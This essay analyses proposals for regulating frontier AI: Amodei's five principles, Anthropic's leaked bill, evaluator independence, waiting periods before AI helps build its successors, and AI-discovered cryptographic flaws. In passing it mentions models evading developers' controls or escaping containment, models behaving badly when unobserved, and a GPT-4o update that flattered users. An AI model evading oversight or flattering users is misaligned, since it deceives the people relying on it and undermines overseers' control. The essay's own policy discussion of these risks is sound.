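Trying the tests before making them compulsory makes sense, because a bad compulsory test would hold back harmless models and let dangerous ones through. Hassabis's condition also implies that nobody has yet shown the tests to be good enough.

Thirty days is enough for expert red-teaming, simulated conversations and a short trial of persuasion, but it is too short to learn whether people become dependent on a chatbot over a year. The schedule alone would therefore keep most society-level effects out of the review. The body could still ask the developer to forecast those effects and plan how to monitor them, but nothing reported about the proposal suggests that it would. The closest the proposal comes is recommending that developers publish system cards (Fortune,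 2026), and today's system cards contain little about effects on society.

Foreign developers are another difficulty. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* pointed out that the only reason Hassabis gave for foreign developers to accept American approval was access to the American market. That is a strong reason for a company that sells a hosted service, but a much weaker one for a company that publishes its model's weights abroad, because Americans could download them anyway.

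### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would reach further into the laboratory. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five elements:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
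2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine every frontier model.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without people. One form would be a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to develop its successors.
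5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The government could block a commercial release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic had experienced such a decision in June, when it lost Fable 5 for 19 days over evidence that the government never published.

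He also wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that states "should be free to go further in most areas".

### The bill Anthropic circulated

Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a confidential and considerably weaker bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk above the thresholds in California's SB 53 (50 people or $1 billion) to block a model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Like California's definition, this test leaves out most societal consequences.

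The main alternative was the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about advanced AI. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, nevertheless found Anthropic's bill weaker in several ways. Anthropic's bill would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group,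 objected that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic's bill also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so any change would need a new act of Congress. This reliance on Congress is odd from a company whose chief executive, Amodei, has complained about slow institutions. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes politics as moving much more slowly than AI.

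Although critical of the bill, Hashim thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also found it stronger in some respects, but doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the text put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Some ideas, such as pacing, were too new to have legal wording. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft shown to lawmakers becomes the starting point for bargaining, even if its sponsor would like more. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise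 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised a revision. Amodei's November principles meet several of the objections, notably those about licensed testers and state law, but they are an outline and mostly leave open who would have to prove what, which depends on a bill's wording.

### Where the social effects went

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that began this series, listed serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, along with loss of control and misuse. By November, the list of things evaluators would test for no longer included economic disruption.

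There is a reasonable case for leaving job losses out of the tests that can stop a release. A government that can block a product needs narrow grounds for doing so, because otherwise it could block anything. Officials can at least try to measure whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but they have no comparable test for whether it will keep young accountants from getting their first jobs. A power to refuse models on that basis would also invite lobbying from every threatened trade.

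This is a reason to limit the power to block a release, but it doesn't explain why the risk assessment, which developers would write themselves, should be equally narrow. Amodei's first principle could require a forecast of effects on employment or users' mental health without letting anyone block a release because of that forecast.

The British proposal uses broader terms but gives less detail. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. "Beneficial use" could cover employment or public health if governments chose to read it that way, but so far the term has not been spelled out. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a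 British AI bill. The compact might create a norm between governments, which would matter most for countries without their own testing institute.

Only the reforms that Reuel and colleagues recommended, after their study of developers' reports, start from social impact. They proposed:

- standard templates, so that developers answer the same questions in a comparable form
- safe harbours, which protect researchers who test a system in good faith from lawsuits or the loss of their accounts
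- shared infrastructure for collecting and comparing evaluations, so that outsiders do not each have to start again.

A template would work well for facts that the company already has. If it included a box for annotators' pay, readers could at least see when a developer left it blank. It would work less well for effects that nobody has measured, because a developer could fill the space with general remarks, as many authors did in the NeurIPS impact statements. Safe harbours and shared infrastructure would help outsiders mainly after release. None of these reforms would let anyone delay a product. They would therefore cost little and be unlikely to create a gatekeeper, but a developer could easily ignore them unless a law or a large customer required them.

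### Who pays the evaluators, and what they can see

Anthropic's bill would let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But an evaluator who reports an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, as the bill would require, may be paid in full and never hired again. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Licensing would set a minimum standard for quality, but auditors would still have an incentive to please the laboratories that hire them.

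A FINRA-style body would handle payment better, because companies would fund it jointly and no single developer would choose its examiner. Developers could still act together to keep its budget small or its standards low, so the government would need to continue supervising the body after approving its creation. The earlier idea of a neutral board for staged releases has the same advantage over today's market, in which some developers pay their evaluators.

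Access has improved faster than funding. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices in September. Amodei writes that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and that a White House accord on "super intelligence" recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Embedded evaluators can learn things they couldn't learn by testing a finished model, such as whether managers overrode testers' doubts before a launch, as OpenAI's did before releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

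Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for close access may hesitate to embarrass it. If the law guarantees access, as Amodei proposes, the company can't withdraw it after an unwelcome report. It would also help if evaluators could publish without the company's consent, except for details that would aid an attacker.

Independence does not make up for weak tests. An outside examiner would face the same uncertainty that Anthropic's staff faced over the biological threshold for Mythos 5, or that clinicians faced when they disagreed about ChatGPT's replies on mental health. A regulator that treated a score from such a test as pass or fail would claim more precision than the science supports.

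The proposals also draw their assessors from a narrow group. Hassabis wanted a board of "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives", which leaves out teachers, doctors, trade unions and people who were refused a loan by software. That is probably right for a test of hacking ability, since the general public has little to add about memory errors, but it is a serious omission when assessing social effects. People who have claimed benefits through an automated system know which mistakes are hard to appeal, and content moderators know how the work affects their sleep. They can also tell assessors which effects matter to them, a question of values that technical skill can't settle.

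Consultation can also fail if a company chooses agreeable participants or asks for comments too late, as Facebook's consultants did in Myanmar. An assessment panel would therefore need to meet while staff can still change the product, and the developer would need to answer the panel's objections in writing.

### Consequences that begin before release

A model can affect the public even if the company never sells it, because it can speed up the development of the next one. The assumption behind tying a review to release, that a model affects nobody outside the company until then, has therefore become hard to defend. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If that pace lasts, a year's improvement would arrive in little more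 than six months. That would roughly halve the time schools and employers have to adapt, and the time anyone has to measure the previous model's effects.

Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, and the arithmetic mostly supports that criticism.

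A waiting period delays progress by much less than its length, because researchers go on using the previous model. If a new model would let them work 20% faster, then during a 14-day wait they do 14 days' work instead of 16.8. Once they have the new model, they make up the missing 2.8 days' work in about 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 15 days. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations. On these invented figures, six 14-day waits would postpone it by two weeks in total.

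The 14-day wait does very little to slow development and is more useful as time for inspection. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and evaluators could use the two weeks to look for signs that the model behaves badly when nobody is watching. Anthropic may lengthen the period later. Amodei called the company's other delay, of at least six weeks before pretraining the next model, very substantial given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. During that delay, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems.

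The waiting period covers only research aimed at improving AI. The company could still use a new model internally for anything else from the first day, including work on the cryptography that protects other people's secrets.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name any algorithms, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the US government's post-quantum standards (encryption designed to resist quantum computers) were unaffected.

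Anthropic had published a milder case in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so the company could explain its methods. In the later case, both companies restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery.

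On 2 December three federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, one of the three, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat", and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings rattled markets. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the replacement of their own encryption forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, and they support the government's call for everyone to move faster. Many of the organisations that have to do this work will never have used either company's models.

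A standards body that received models 30 days before launch would probably have learned of all this too late. Amodei's plan would have required an assessment when internal use began. The assessment's writers could hardly have predicted a particular mathematical discovery, but they could have decided in advance whom to tell about one, how quickly, and who inside the company would see it.

The companies defend the testing, and their argument is strong. The flaws existed before anyone looked, other laboratories could find them, and an early discovery gives defenders time. In cryptography, people come to trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it. So the episode is a better reason to regulate what follows such tests than to stop them. At present two companies and the government they consult decide what the rest of the world learns. The Rupture Brief objects to that concentration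 of knowledge. But publishing the flaws now could do more harm, and people can protect themselves by moving to the new standards without knowing which old algorithms failed. Foreign governments and operators of essential services have a reasonable claim to earlier private warning, but the joint statement mentions consulting only the US government.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Compliance costs give large companies an advantage, and a speed limit on the whole industry might also preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect.

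Amodei had heard the accusation before, and his main reply is that voluntary restraint fails if a single company defects, so rules have to bind every company, including Anthropic. He can also point to sacrifices Anthropic has made alone. These are some evidence of sincerity, but they don't settle the matter, because a company can sincerely believe in a rule that also benefits it.

The leaked bill suggests a different kind of capture from the one Sacks had in mind. It would mainly benefit any developer that the government wanted to stop. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. After June, that fear is understandable, and a court hearing is a reasonable protection against officials who act on secret evidence. But one company's bad experience with a single decision is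 a poor basis for setting the standard of proof for all such decisions.

Lawmakers can reduce the risk and still keep the rules. They can exempt small developers, stop the largest ones from drafting the rules, and require assessments only where a system's capability or reach justifies the cost. The body Hassabis proposes needs particular care because the firms it examines would fund it.

### Antitrust

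Competitors who agree to slow down may break the law even if they mean well, because to customers, an agreement to delay better products looks much like an agreement to restrict supply. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement.

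Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The problem is smaller for most of these measures than the lawsuit might suggest. Anthropic chose its 14-day wait alone, and publishing a test for emotional reliance requires no agreement about when to sell anything. A statutory waiting period would be the government's decision rather than a bargain between competitors. Hassabis's suggestion that an industry body might coordinate a slowdown carries more legal risk, and would be much safer if a public authority ordered the slowdown.

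### Competition with China

Any delay in the United States could help Chinese developers catch up. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing both sides instead. The United States would regulate its own companies while blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, protecting model weights, and cracking down on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's output. He also wants the United States to work with China on safety.

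Whether that would keep the gap open depends on how well the controls work, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to evade them. The objection applies much more strongly to limits on training and internal research than to social assessment. A company can continue training its next model while it spends a month studying how a new companion chatbot affects teenagers, and a government can use the finished model for defence without releasing it to teenagers.

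### Paperwork

More assessment could produce only more documents, as it often has with environmental reviews and ethics flags at ICLR. A developer facing five overlapping regimes might hire a department to write reports while its engineers kept working as before.

Embedded evaluators are a partial answer because they can compare the report with what staff do. Compulsory incident reporting is another because it lets outsiders check an earlier assessment against what later went wrong. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that disclosing errors would influence how companies behave, and that society needs expertise "that is not owned by AI companies". Short assessments with a few checkable predictions would also be harder to treat as a formality than 300 pages of test results.

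### Prospects in Congress

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, and doubts that enough Republicans will join them to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate, having seen the harm of doing nothing. She thinks legislators will probably concentrate on national security and on AI that can hack banks and governments. Congress may also try again to pass a national privacy law, which would bring at least one of the base-level categories under federal rules.
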